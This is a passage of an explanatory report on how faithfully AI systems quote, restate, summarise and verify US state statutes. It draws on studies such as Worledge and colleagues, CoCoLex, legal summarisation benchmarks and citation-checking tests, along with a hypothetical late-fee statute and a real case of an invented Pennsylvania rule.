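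An **entailed** answer follows from the statute and the facts in the question, as in "Yes. Your helper worked in 25 different weeks, and Colorado's test requires only 20." This answers the owner's question, but checking it means checking both the statute and the facts. It omits the wage test, which does no harm here because the stall qualifies without it.

An abstractive answer might read, "Yes, you are an employer, so you need to register with the state and pay premiums every quarter." Section 8-70-113 supports only the claim that the owner is an employer. The rest may be right, and is probably what the owner most needs to know, but the owner would have to find another provision to confirm it.

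### "Twenty days" or "20 weeks"

Restating the same rule in shorthand can cause trouble. The federal test closely resembles Colorado's. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021) explains that the federal test covers anyone with a worker "on at least one day in each of 20 weeks". The heading of the table just below shortens this to the "20 weeks/$1,500 rule", which omits that one day in each week is enough. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) likewise gives Colorado's test as "20 weeks or $1,500 in any qtr", and has the same entry for 28 other states.

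The shorthand lets a reader compare 53 jurisdictions in one column, and specialists know what it means, but the stall owner might not. The helper has worked only 25 days, far less than twenty weeks of work, so the owner could wrongly conclude that the law does not apply.

Shortening the rule to "20 days" causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a toy shop's only employee works every weekday of the four weeks before Christmas at $70 a day. That is twenty days of work, but in only four different weeks, and the wages come to $1,400. The shop fails both tests, but an owner who read the shortened rule would think it had passed one.

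Gemini gave the federal threshold as 20 weeks and Colorado's as 20 days, and in LaborBench, Hariri and Ho counted "20 weeks" as an error. But their table's heading includes "20 Weeks/$1,500 Rule", and the model's reply repeats the phrase in a sample exchange about Alaska, so Gemini may have picked up "20 weeks" from the Department's wording. By the Department's usage, that figure was right for both laws. Gemini's mistake was to treat "20 days" and "20 weeks" as different rules, when each phrase gives half of the same rule.

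People drop conditions too. The U.S. Department of Labor gives Arkansas's test for who is an employer as "One employee for 10 or more days in a CY" (calendar year), while the sample table from Hariri and Ho gives only "1 employee". The yes/no answer is the same in both, but a shop that hired one person for a single week would be an employer only under the shorter version.

### What readers gained and lost

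Worledge and colleagues measured the trade-off by having people rate seven systems' answers to 480 questions. The questions were ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require facts from several sources, and health questions.

Five of the systems each produced one of the five forms. The researchers based all five on the same source passages to keep the comparison fair. GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then reworked that answer into the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from memory, then Google's Vertex software looked for supporting sources. The seventh was Google's Gemini as of August and September 2024.

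Thirty-one American crowd workers rated how useful the answers seemed and judged whether the citations supported every claim in a sentence, while the researchers timed them. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the answers that quoted most to those that restated most. The share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long.

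All three of these figures involve the system that looked for sources after writing. The results for the other systems show that rewording had a much smaller effect on support. The percentages in this table come from the paper's counts of sentences:

| System | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported | Unsupported sentences with no citation at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 68% |
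| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 29% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 20% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-4 with sources found afterward | 34 | 43% | 68% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 84% |

Entailed answers had only five points less support than quoted ones and were about two-fifths shorter. Support fell much further when GPT-4 wrote from memory and software then looked for sources, because the software often chose passages that shared keywords with a sentence but did not support it. A legal tool that selects provisions first and writes from them should therefore be able to restate the law and keep most of its support.

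The last column shows a drawback of restating that the support scores don't show. Unsupported sentences in quoted answers usually had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, two-thirds of the unsupported sentences had a good citation that covered only part of what they claimed, so a reader has to compare the sentence with the source to notice the gap.

Comparing a paraphrase with its source takes time. Paraphrasing quotations, with no other change, made a sentence take over 40% longer to check. However, that figure is for single sentences, and the entailed answers had far fewer of them (776 in all, compared with 1,381 for the quoted answers). An entailed sentence could take almost 1.8 times as long to check as a quoted one before the whole answer took longer.

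Usefulness clearly rose, but the exact figure of 200% means little. The raters used a scale from 1 to 3, so an average rating could rise by 200% only by going from the lowest possible score to the highest. The researchers probably rescaled the ratings. If a rating of 1 counts as zero, for example, a rise from 1.5 to 2.5 becomes a rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which is 200% instead of 67%.

Perceived usefulness is also different from correctness. The crowd workers judged whether an answer addressed the question briefly and in a suitable style, and they often didn't know enough to tell whether it was true. A short, confident but wrong answer to the stall owner could have scored well.

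None of the test's four sets of questions was designed to test legal answers, although at least one of the Google searches was about law. The test also dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes when they reword a source, but a reader checking them still has to compare two wordings. This may well take longer with statutes than with the web pages in the test, because statutes have longer sentences and more cross-references.

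### The case for quoting

A quotation preserves the words a court would interpret and leaves a system less room for error. In a sample of 1,383 citations from quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found three that did not support the answer, all because the quotation was out of context. In one, GPT-4 quoted an option from a multiple-choice question about India's constitution as if it were a fact. The expired rule at the top of Colorado's definition could mislead a reader in the same way.

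People also seem to want sources when a lot depends on the answer. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that those who had used both search engines and chatbots without citations preferred search engines for high-stakes questions. The researchers recommend extractive or quoted answers for lawyers looking for legal documents, since the lawyers will write the argument themselves.

The main weakness of a quotation is that it can be accurate and still leave out something important. A later line in Public.Law's copy excludes some employers from Colorado's two tests, based on kinds of workers defined in §§ 8-70-118 to 8-70-121, which cover nonprofit organizations, hospitals and colleges, farm labor and domestic service. A family with a nanny would therefore need a different part of the law. A neighboring section, § 8-70-129, has the heading "Employment does not include - spouse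 - minor". If the flower stall's helper is the owner's teenage child, the Saturdays may not count, and a reader could not learn this from the quoted test.

Even a quotation can leave out part of a rule. Hariri and Ho quote Colorado's twenty-day test with an ellipsis in place of "or during the preceding calendar year". The omission doesn't affect their point that the state and federal texts are similar. But a shop owner who had staff last year and has none now could read the shortened quotation and wrongly conclude that she is no longer an employer.

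Quotations also often fail to answer the question. One question in the test by Worledge and colleagues was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer correctly identified one director as Argentine and the other as British, but did not state that the answer was no. The researchers examined 40 quoted answers of this kind that had received less than the top rating for usefulness, and about half had the same problem. Answering a question about state law also often requires combining a rule with a definition and the user's own facts, which people who ask such questions may find hard to do themselves.

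### The case for restating, and what can go wrong

A restatement can replace terms such as "employing unit" with familiar words, which is why Worledge and colleagues recommend paraphrased or entailed answers for explaining legal documents to the public. They add that an expert still has to verify the result.

Restating a statute in even slightly different words can change its meaning. Suppose a statute provides that an agency "may" cancel a debt if repayment would cause hardship. If an AI system restates this as "must", a debtor in hardship might think cancellation is a right rather than the agency's choice, and stop paying.

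The opposite change, from "must" in the statute to "may" in the answer, is harder to catch. An agency that must cancel a debt is also allowed to cancel it, so the answer arguably meets the definition of an entailed sentence, which can claim less than its source. But the debtor would not learn from the answer that they have a right to have the debt canceled.

Shortening a rule has similar effects. Let *A* stand for having a worker on twenty days, *B* for those days being in different weeks, *D* for paying $1,500 in a quarter, and *C* for being an employer. For an ordinary business, Colorado's rule is:

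((*A* and *B*) or *D*) ⇒ *C*

If a system drops *B*, the answer becomes "anyone with a worker on twenty days is an employer". The statute does not entail this broader rule, so a careful check against the source should catch the error. It should also catch a dropped exception, provided the exception is in the text used for the check.

If the system drops *D* instead, the answer becomes "anyone with a worker on twenty days in different weeks is an employer". This passes because it is true and fully supported, and the definition of an entailed sentence does not require it to be complete. But a café owner who paid someone $3,000 for one busy month could read it and wrongly conclude that the law does not apply to her.

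A strict paraphrase would prevent this because it has to keep everything in the cited passages, but it would also keep much of the length and complexity that made the user want a restatement. In the test by Worledge and colleagues, paraphrased answers were slightly longer than quoted ones.

Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the most important parts of an answer and restating the rest. The flower stall's owner could get a "yes", the reason in plain words, and the quotation "each day being in a different calendar week" with its subsection number. A good answer would also include a question about whether the helper is a relative. The owner could act on this answer and check the most important condition without reading the whole section.

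### Software that favors copying

*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which changes how a model selects words so that it is more likely to copy from the text it has been given, especially when its confidence in the next word is low.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. CoCoLex calculates a second set of probabilities from the source. For each position in the source passages, it stores the model's internal numbers and the token that comes next. As the model writes, CoCoLex finds the stored positions whose numbers are closest to the current ones and favors the tokens that followed them. If the model has just written "on each of twenty", the closest match in Colorado's statute is probably the same phrase, and the next word there is "days".

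CoCoLex then combines the two sets. The final probability of a token is:

λ × (model's probability) + (1 − λ) × (copying probability)

The weight λ on the model's own choice is *e*^(−*H*), where *H* measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. *H* ranges from 0, when the model gives one token all the probability, to 1, when it gives every token equal probability, so λ falls from 1 to about 0.37.

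This formula has a limited effect on a choice between two words. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is evenly split between "may" and "must", and the source has "may". Being split between only two of 32,000 tokens counts as very little uncertainty, so *H* is only about 0.07 and λ is about 0.94. The probability of "may" becomes 0.94 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.53, just enough to make it the more likely word. If the model had instead given "must" 60% and "may" 40%, "may" would reach only about 0.44 and the error would remain. The real software also averages λ over recent tokens, so the numbers would vary, but the formula will mostly fail to correct a model that is confident in the wrong word.

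Santosh and colleagues tested the method with two small open models on five sets of legal texts, none of them US state statutes. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for one of the models, Mistral 7B, first with ordinary writing and then with CoCoLex:

| Source texts | Faithfulness to the source | Agreement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 76 → 81 | 68 → 71 |
| Australian law | 60 → 61 | 41 → 50 |
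| Abu Dhabi financial regulations | 91 → 96 | 73 → 86 |
| European Court of Human Rights judgments | 90 → 92 | 53 → 60 |
| US federal court decisions | 74 → 80 | 42 → 58 |

Both scores improved on every set. The other model, Saul 7B, which has extra training on legal text, gained 6 to 12 points in faithfulness. The answers stayed about as fluent as before.

These gains partly reflect how the researchers measured them. A scoring program compared each answer with the source, and copied sentences match the text they came from. The reference answers for the Abu Dhabi regulations are also extracts, so copying raises scores there too. Neither score directly measures whether an answer left out an exception the user needed.

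A legal expert also rated answers to 25 questions about human rights judgments on a five-point scale. The average faithfulness rating rose from 4.24 to 4.44, and the average correctness rating rose from 4.40 to 4.64. These ratings support the automatic scores, but with one rater and so few questions, the improvement could be partly due to chance.

In the paper's introduction, the researchers say CoCoLex adds no overhead, but in their own timing test it took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary text generation. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a customer of a closed service such as ChatGPT could not add it.

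The researchers supplied the relevant documents, so the test did not include finding the right law. An extended version can copy from anywhere in those documents, not only from the passages retrieved from them. With Saul 7B, it raised faithfulness to the retrieved passages from 63 to 73 on US federal decisions but lowered it from 91 to 88 on human rights judgments, and it took two to three times as long as ordinary writing. With a statute, this version might pick up an exception further down the same document. But if the system had only § 8-70-113, it could copy Colorado's definition exactly and still omit that the flower stall owner's teenage child might not count.

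## How far can an automatic summary of a statute be trusted?

A summary leaves things out by design, so it has all the risks of a restatement. It also has a risk that the flower stall owner's answer did not, because the software often writes it before anyone has asked a question, and everyone who opens that section of the statute then sees the same few sentences.

### Where readers find these summaries

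LexisNexis' *AI Generated Statute Summaries Are Now Available* (2024) announced ready-made summaries in Lexis+ AI of the 50,000 federal and state statutes that users open most often. Each summary gives the statute's topics, key requirements and the people or organizations it targets. Even if all 50,000 were state sections, they would make up less than 3% of the sections in StateCodes. LexisNexis presents the summaries as a quick way to see whether a statute is relevant, a more modest aim than stating the law. The short notice does not mention human review or explain what happens to a summary when a legislature amends the statute.

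LexisNexis also produces AI summaries of bills and regulations in State Net, its service for tracking them. According to a company help page, the summaries cover bills loaded after December 16, 2025, and regulations loaded after March 5, 2026. They can include changes from earlier law, compliance requirements and penalties. Each new version of a text gets a new summary, so an amended bill should not keep an outdated one. The service does not produce AI summaries of budget bills, ballot measures or local ordinances, or of texts under 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) or over 500,000. Because a bill is only a proposal, even an accurate summary could mislead a reader who takes it for current law.

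LexisNexis' *Innovation With Integrity* states that the State Net model works only from the document it is summarizing and cannot refer to earlier versions. This seems to conflict with the help page, which lists "key changes from prior law or previous versions" among the contents of a summary. Some changes are visible within a single bill. Ohio's bills, for example, reprint the old words crossed out, so a model could describe the change if its copy keeps the strikethrough. It would usually need both drafts to describe what changed between them. Neither page mentions human review.

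Restricting the model to the official text prevents errors from unreliable websites. The model can still misread that text, and it may not have definitions elsewhere in the code that a bill relies on.

Google places an AI-generated summary above its ordinary search results and links to the web pages the summary is based on, which can include a company's blog post as well as the law itself.

### How a summary differs from an answer

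A system could use the facts in the tenant's question about a $40 penalty to choose what to include in its answer. But a summary of the same section has to serve that tenant, a landlord drafting a lease and a lawyer who wants to know the penalty, though each needs a different part of the section.

The obvious solution is to include everything, but most sections are short and full of conditions, so there would be little left to cut.

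Stored summaries also go out of date. Each one describes the section as it stood when the software wrote it, so after an amendment it may be wrong until someone replaces it. A system that answers on request uses whatever copy of the code it has that day.

A provider could have software compare each section's current text with the version that was summarized, and withdraw the summary if they differ. This would catch most amendments, but not a change elsewhere in the code that affects what the section means. Suppose the legislature rewrote a separate definition of "landlord" to exclude university dormitories. The text of the late-fee section would stay the same, but its summary would now mislead students.

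### A faulty summary, marked up

Suppose that § 8-12, the invented late-fee statute, also had a penalty:

> (d) A landlord who violates subsection (b) shall refund the late fee. If the violation was knowing, a court may also award the tenant up to $500.

An AI system summarizes the whole section like this:

> A landlord may not charge a late fee until rent is five days overdue. A landlord who charges one sooner must refund it within 30 days and pay the tenant $500.

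The first sentence copies subsection (b) exactly, and the second seems to follow (d). The summary has six errors in 31 words:

| In the summary | In the statute | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about weekly rentals | (c) exempts them | Omitted exception | A weekly tenant refuses to pay a lawful fee |
| "Late fee", with no definition | (a) covers any charge for overdue rent | Omitted definition | A tenant thinks a "penalty" falls outside the rule |
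| "within 30 days" | No deadline | Addition | A tenant waits a month before complaining |
| Nothing about knowledge | Only a knowing violation can lead to an award | Omitted condition | A landlord who miscounted the days pays $500 |
| "must ... pay" | A court "may" award | Change of force | A tenant expects the money as a right |
| "$500" | "up to $500" | Omitted limit | A tenant turns down a fair settlement of $300 |

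The summary would still help someone who only wanted to know whether § 8-12 is about late fees. But it leaves out the subsection on weekly rentals, so a lawyer looking for special rules on those rentals might wrongly conclude that the section is irrelevant.

Researchers have listed such errors so that people or software can label them consistently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten categories of error in summaries of financial texts, including omitted qualifiers, over-generalization and dropped negations. The missing "up to" and the missing condition about knowledge above are omitted qualifiers. No category specifically covers changing "may" to "must".

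*JUDGEBERT* (2025) covers simplified legal sentences and includes a category for inconsistent terms. If a summary of § 8-12 switched between "late fee" and "penalty", a reader could think they were two different charges. The *JUDGEBERT* annotators were mostly reluctant to call a simplified sentence equivalent to the original, so the researchers avoided a top rating that would certify that the legal meaning was perfectly preserved.

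### Why word-overlap scores miss these errors

A popular way to score a summary is to count the words it shares with one written by a person. One such score, ROUGE-2, counts shared pairs of neighboring words. Suppose the human summary of § 8-12 includes "A court may award the tenant up to $500", which has eight pairs. Here are two automatic versions:

| Automatic version | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 | Correct? |
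|---|---|---|---|
| "A court must award the tenant up to $500" | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | No |
| "The judge can order payment of at most $500 to the renter" | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The wrong version scores far higher because it changes only one word. A related score, ROUGE-L, works much like the score in the German recitation test and has the same weakness.

Neither score uses the statute. If the human summary leaves out weekly rentals, an automatic summary's score doesn't drop for leaving them out too. One that includes them may score lower, because the extra words match nothing in the human summary.

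Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement*, showed how much these scores can miss. They used several systems to summarize 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments, then compared the results with summaries by legal experts. Three of the systems were extractive. The abstractive ones included ChatGPT, the older OpenAI model Davinci, and two smaller models built for legal texts, Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED.

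The researchers also measured how consistent the summaries were with the judgment itself. They used a program called SummaC to estimate how likely each sentence of a summary was to follow from some sentence in the judgment. As a simpler check, they counted how many of the summary's numbers appeared in the judgment.

| System | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | SummaC | Numbers found in the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
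| Legal-LED, with extra training on Indian judgments | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 98% |
| Legal-Pegasus, with the same extra training | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.74 | over 99% |
| CaseSummarizer (extractive) | 0.24 | 0.22 | not scored | not scored |
| Davinci | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 96% |
| Legal-LED, with US training only | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 82% |

Deroy and colleagues conclude that abstractive models often outperform extractive ones on overlap with reference summaries. This holds mainly for the two abstractive models with extra training on Indian judgments, and only their lead on ROUGE-L was statistically significant. ChatGPT and Davinci, which are also abstractive, mostly scored below the extractive systems.

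The abstractive summaries also contained serious errors. Summarizing a contempt of court case, ChatGPT reported that four people had been found guilty and sentenced, but they were the lawyers who had argued the appeal. Davinci described Deoria, a place in India, as a language. Legal-LED, which was trained on American cases, attributed a ruling in the Indian case to a federal court in New York.

A check on names would miss ChatGPT's mistake, because all four names are in the judgment. In the faulty summary of § 8-12, the number check would flag the invented 30 days but accept the five days and the $500, although the amount in the statute is "up to" $500. Neither check can detect an omission, because both examine only what the summary contains.

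SummaC has problems too. It scored the US-trained Legal-LED, which inserted American courts into Indian cases, above ChatGPT and Davinci, which the researchers did not see make that error. Deroy and colleagues did not score the extractive systems, which copy sentences from the source, because they wrote that such summaries would get a perfect score by definition. But *SinBrief* (2026), a study of legal summaries in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, found unexpectedly low SummaC scores for two extractive systems.

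The Indian study does not give an error rate for today's models, because the researchers looked for errors in sentences that had already scored badly and the models are now old. ChatGPT and Davinci could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, including their own output, so the researchers split the judgments into pieces, and many sentences broke off where two pieces met. Most statute sections would have fit within that limit. A current model is unlikely to break off sentences this way when summarizing a statute, but it could still leave out a subsection.

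### What newer studies have measured

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts ranged from Chinese fiction to European Union legal acts in 24 languages. Raters who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human summary above any given model's 66–90% of the time.

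Human summaries led automatic ones by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale for faithfulness and for how much useful information they contained. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than humans on coherence. This is a problem for anyone reading about an unfamiliar law, because a summary that reads better may be less faithful.

These figures combine all five kinds of text, so they do not show the size of the gap for legislation alone. Also, the raters were crowd workers, who could easily miss a legal condition. However, the human advantage grew when Liu and colleagues used newly written summaries that the models could not have seen in training.

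Thomson Reuters ran a test closer to state law. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models summarize US and California bills. A Claude model compared each summary with a reference and graded it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. The large models averaged between 82.5 and 90.0 out of 100 on legal summarization, and Thomson Reuters' own model tied for the highest score.

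The score combines several qualities, so a summary could make up for a missing exception by being clear and concise. A score of 90 therefore does not mean that 90% of the sentences were correct. Bills also differ from codified sections, which may have been amended over decades and rely on definitions in other chapters.

Models seem to have more trouble staying faithful to legal texts than to others. *MÖVE* (2026), a test for the German public sector, had models answer questions from supplied documents. Faithfulness averaged 0.54 on a set of legal texts of about 5,500 words each and 0.76 on two other sets. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the legal questions and answers came from websites and the supplied text may not support all of them.

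There is almost no evidence on how far AI summaries of state statutes can be trusted. Hariri and Ho wrote in 2025 that nobody had systematically evaluated the accuracy and risks of using AI to simplify statutes, although at least one state was already doing it. Searches in December 2026 found no study that measures how faithfully AI summarizes sections of state codes. Such a test would not be hard to design. Lawyers could list the rules, conditions, exceptions and penalties in a few hundred sections, then mark which ones each summary kept, changed or left out.

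### The Pennsylvania rule that did not exist

Above the Law's *Google’s AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026) reports that a Google search for "Pennsylvania AI disclosure lawyers" returned an AI summary listing "mandatory disclosure" of generative AI in court filings as a key development. Adding "August 2024" to the search produced the claim that Pennsylvania "mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions" as of that month.

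Pennsylvania had no such statewide rule, according to the law firm Montgomery McCracken's guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Legal Practice*. *Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200* (2024), from the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia Bar Associations, gives lawyers ethical guidance on AI but ends with a caveat that it is "advisory only".

Brian Alenduff, a consultant who tracks court rules on AI, investigated and concluded that the error probably began with a blog post by Paxton, a company that sells an AI legal assistant. Paxton's *2025 State Bar Guidance on Legal AI* (2025) has almost the same sentence and the same date, and Google listed the post among its sources. The post does not name the bar opinion in its Pennsylvania entry, but if Paxton meant to describe it, the changes were large:

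| In Paxton's post | In the bar opinion | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandates" disclosure | Lawyers "should be transparent" with courts, clients and colleagues | Change of force |
| "all court submissions" | An example of one federal judge who requires disclosure | Over-generalization |
| "Implementation: August 2024" | No implementation date | Addition |

The opinion does not date from August either, since the associations issued it on May 22, according to Tort Talk's *Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association Issue a Joint Formal Opinion* (2024). Paxton's post also advises lawyers to check all summaries against primary sources, and doing so would have exposed the mistake.

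Google's summary matched its source, but the source was wrong, so opening the link would have seemed to confirm the rule. Above the Law found that a second website had repeated Paxton's wording, so even a reader who looked for another source could have found one that stated the same rule.

In a German case over Google's summaries, by contrast, a reader could have found the error by opening the source. UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims that linked two local publishers to scams. Google's summary had cited a law firm's warning notice, but the notice was about another company.

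Someone who learned that the Pennsylvania rule was false could still wrongly conclude that no court in the state requires disclosure. Some federal judges there do, including Judge Michael Baylson, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. A lawyer in his court who relied on "no statewide rule" could violate his requirement.

The Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that a committee advising the Pennsylvania Supreme Court has proposed requiring anyone who uses AI for a court filing to certify that they have thoroughly reviewed its accuracy. The review would cover summaries of legal principles as well as citations and quotations. The public had until November 24, 2026, to comment, and the justices would then have to vote on any final version.

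## Can software check whether the law supports an answer?

Software can compare an AI answer with the statutes it cites and withhold the parts that fail the check. It is good at detecting section numbers that do not exist, but much less reliable at detecting when a real section does not support a claim. It also usually misses what an answer leaves out.

### Five checks on one answer

Suppose the tenant with the $40 penalty gets this answer, based on the version of § 8-12 that includes a refund and a possible award of up to $500:

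> A landlord may not charge a late fee "until rent is five days overdue" (§ 8-12(b)). Your landlord must refund the $40 and pay you another $500 (§ 8-12(d)). You can also deduct the $40 from your next rent (§ 8-45).

The checking software first splits the answer into claims, usually with a language model. Here the four claims concern the ban, the refund, the $500 and the deduction. The later steps check only these claims, so they miss the exception for weekly rentals, which the answer omits. A bad split can also separate a claim from its condition.

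Next, the software looks up each cited section in a copy of the code. The invented code has no § 8-45, so the claim about deducting the $40 fails. Any section that exists in the code passes, even one about security deposits.

Software that checks a citation has to match more than the article number, because different laws use the same numbers. In the 20 laws and decrees used in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026), the average cited article number appeared in about six. A stricter check requires the law's name, the section number and the content all to match. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this check to score models on questions about Chinese law. Even the model trained in that study to cite correctly passed on only 38% of the statutes it cited.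 *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check, which finds the real provision closest in meaning to what the model wrote and then compares the details.

The third step checks quotations word for word against the source text. The quotation from subsection (b) passes, but it would fail if it said "six days". Ordinary software can do this almost perfectly if it has the right text and ignores differences in spacing and punctuation. But an accurate quotation of an expired rule also passes, and this step can't check a paraphrase.

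The fourth step tests entailment, or whether the claim follows from the cited text. The $500 claim fails because a court "may" award "up to" that amount, and only for a knowing violation. The refund claim is harder to check because it follows from (b) and (d) only if the tenant doesn't rent by the week. A checker given only those two subsections would pass it, but one given all of § 8-12 might detect the problem.

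To catch exceptions in other sections, a checker needs more text. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) describes a task in COLIEE, a legal AI competition, in which systems decide whether given articles of law entail a statement. For a related task on the Japanese Civil Code, *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes software that also fetches any article cited by the ones it has found. This typically expands a set of 10 articles to 11–17. The same method could give a checker some of the exceptions it needs.

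Finally, the software withholds the claims that failed. The tenant would see the ban and the refund, which are right for a yearly lease. But withholding a claim can also make a good answer misleading. This would happen if the original answer had ended with "This does not apply to weekly rentals" and the checker had wrongly flagged that sentence. It would be safer to show the sentence with a warning or have a person review it.

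Nguyen and colleagues built a system with most of these steps and tested it on 231 questions. It rewrote claims that cited an article it had not retrieved, and claims that the cited article contradicted. It let through claims that the cited article did not address. It also let through claims that ignored an exception, because the researchers worried that a rewrite without a supporting passage would replace one distortion with another. The corrections raised the score for proper citations by only 0.02 to 0.03 and did not reliably improve anything else the researchers measured, including the treatment of exceptions.

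### Three ways to test for support

The entailment step is the hardest to automate, and there are three main methods.

**Similarity scores** measure how closely each sentence of the answer matches each sentence of the source, using shared strings of characters or embeddings. A sentence passes if its best match scores above a set threshold. This can catch a sentence on an unrelated subject, but it may pass "a court must award $500" when the source says "a court may award up to $500", because the two are very similar.

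**Entailment models** estimate whether one text follows from another. They are fairly small and are trained on pairs of texts that people or software have labeled as consistent or inconsistent. They should be more sensitive than similarity scores to a change in the word "may", but many were trained on news or encyclopedia text, which has few provisos.

**A language model used as a judge** checks whether the source supports the answer. It can read a whole section at once and give reasons, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

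Thomson Reuters compared all three in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024). The study started with 573 research questions that the company's staff had put to its Casetext product. Legal professionals had verified that the sources supported the answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o make small changes to the answers to create unsupported versions. One original answer correctly said that someone must keep evidence for a lawsuit until the case is over or they have good reason to stop expecting one. The altered version replaced the second condition with the filing of a motion to dismiss and left the other sentences unchanged.

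| Method | Answers classified correctly | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 50% | 1.2 |
| Entailment model (Vectara's HEM V1) | 60% | 3.0 |
| Smaller model trained on this data | 62% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 76% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing claims one by one | 78% | 26.1 |

About half the answers were altered, so the similarity score did no better than guessing. The best method misclassified more than one answer in five. Its macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers, was 0.77 on the test data. The 0.80 that Trautmann and colleagues highlight comes from the data they used for tuning.

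Splitting the answer into claims scored only one or two points higher than asking GPT-4o directly and took twelve times as long. Newer judges should do better, but the test was easier than real use in one way. The altered answers contained deliberate changes to something the source covered, so a checker could do well without detecting a missing exception.

### Planted errors in legal briefs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested newer systems that can search for the cited source. Of its 1,300 short test texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are AI-written statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

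The table shows the share of errors that two of the systems found in 390 test excerpts. GPT-5 ran in software the researchers had built, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name belongs to a different case | 100% | 84% |
| A quotation has changed words | 95% | 72% |
| The case did not decide what the brief claims | 83% | 66% |
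| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| **All errors (recall)** | 84% | 63% |
| **Flags that were right (precision)** | 41% | 76% |
| **F1** | 55% | 69% |

Claude had the best F1 of the six systems, but it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 missed far fewer, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect, but in their results by type, five of the six systems did worse on page numbers. Page numbers are a special case because many are available only in Westlaw and Lexis. Among errors that change what the law is said to be, both systems in the table missed misrepresentation most often.

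Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The test set has 132 genuine citations that a lookup there doesn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude about 11%. The better systems checked other sources before deciding. GPT-5 also found 17 real mistakes in the lawyers' original briefs, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

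AI models often miss wrong page numbers even when they have the text of the cited page. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal writing and the text it cited. When the text came from an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93–100% of the time. When it came from the wrong page of the right case, they detected the error only 37–61% of the time in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it was on the same topic. Telling them to check that the cited page supported the passage made them catch more errors but also reject more good citations.

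### Checking claim by claim

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested single claims. They had a model write 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, like those lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims. Half contradicted the decision, for instance by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". The remaining quarter added something plausible that was not in the decision, such as a precedent the court never cited.

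Seven models then read each decision in full and labeled the claims. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 97% of them correctly. It may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to collect the sample claims and perhaps to write the test claims.

On average, the models accepted only 4.3% of contradicted claims as supported, but they accepted 15.4% of claims that the decision did not address. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of these unaddressed claims.

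Some of these mistakes happened because models filled gaps in the text from memory. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offense. The claim described the offense as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, and many models marked the claim as supported. The description is accurate, so a lawyer might not mind. But a checker that relies on memory could also approve an answer based on an old version of a statute, when the text it was given no longer supports that answer.

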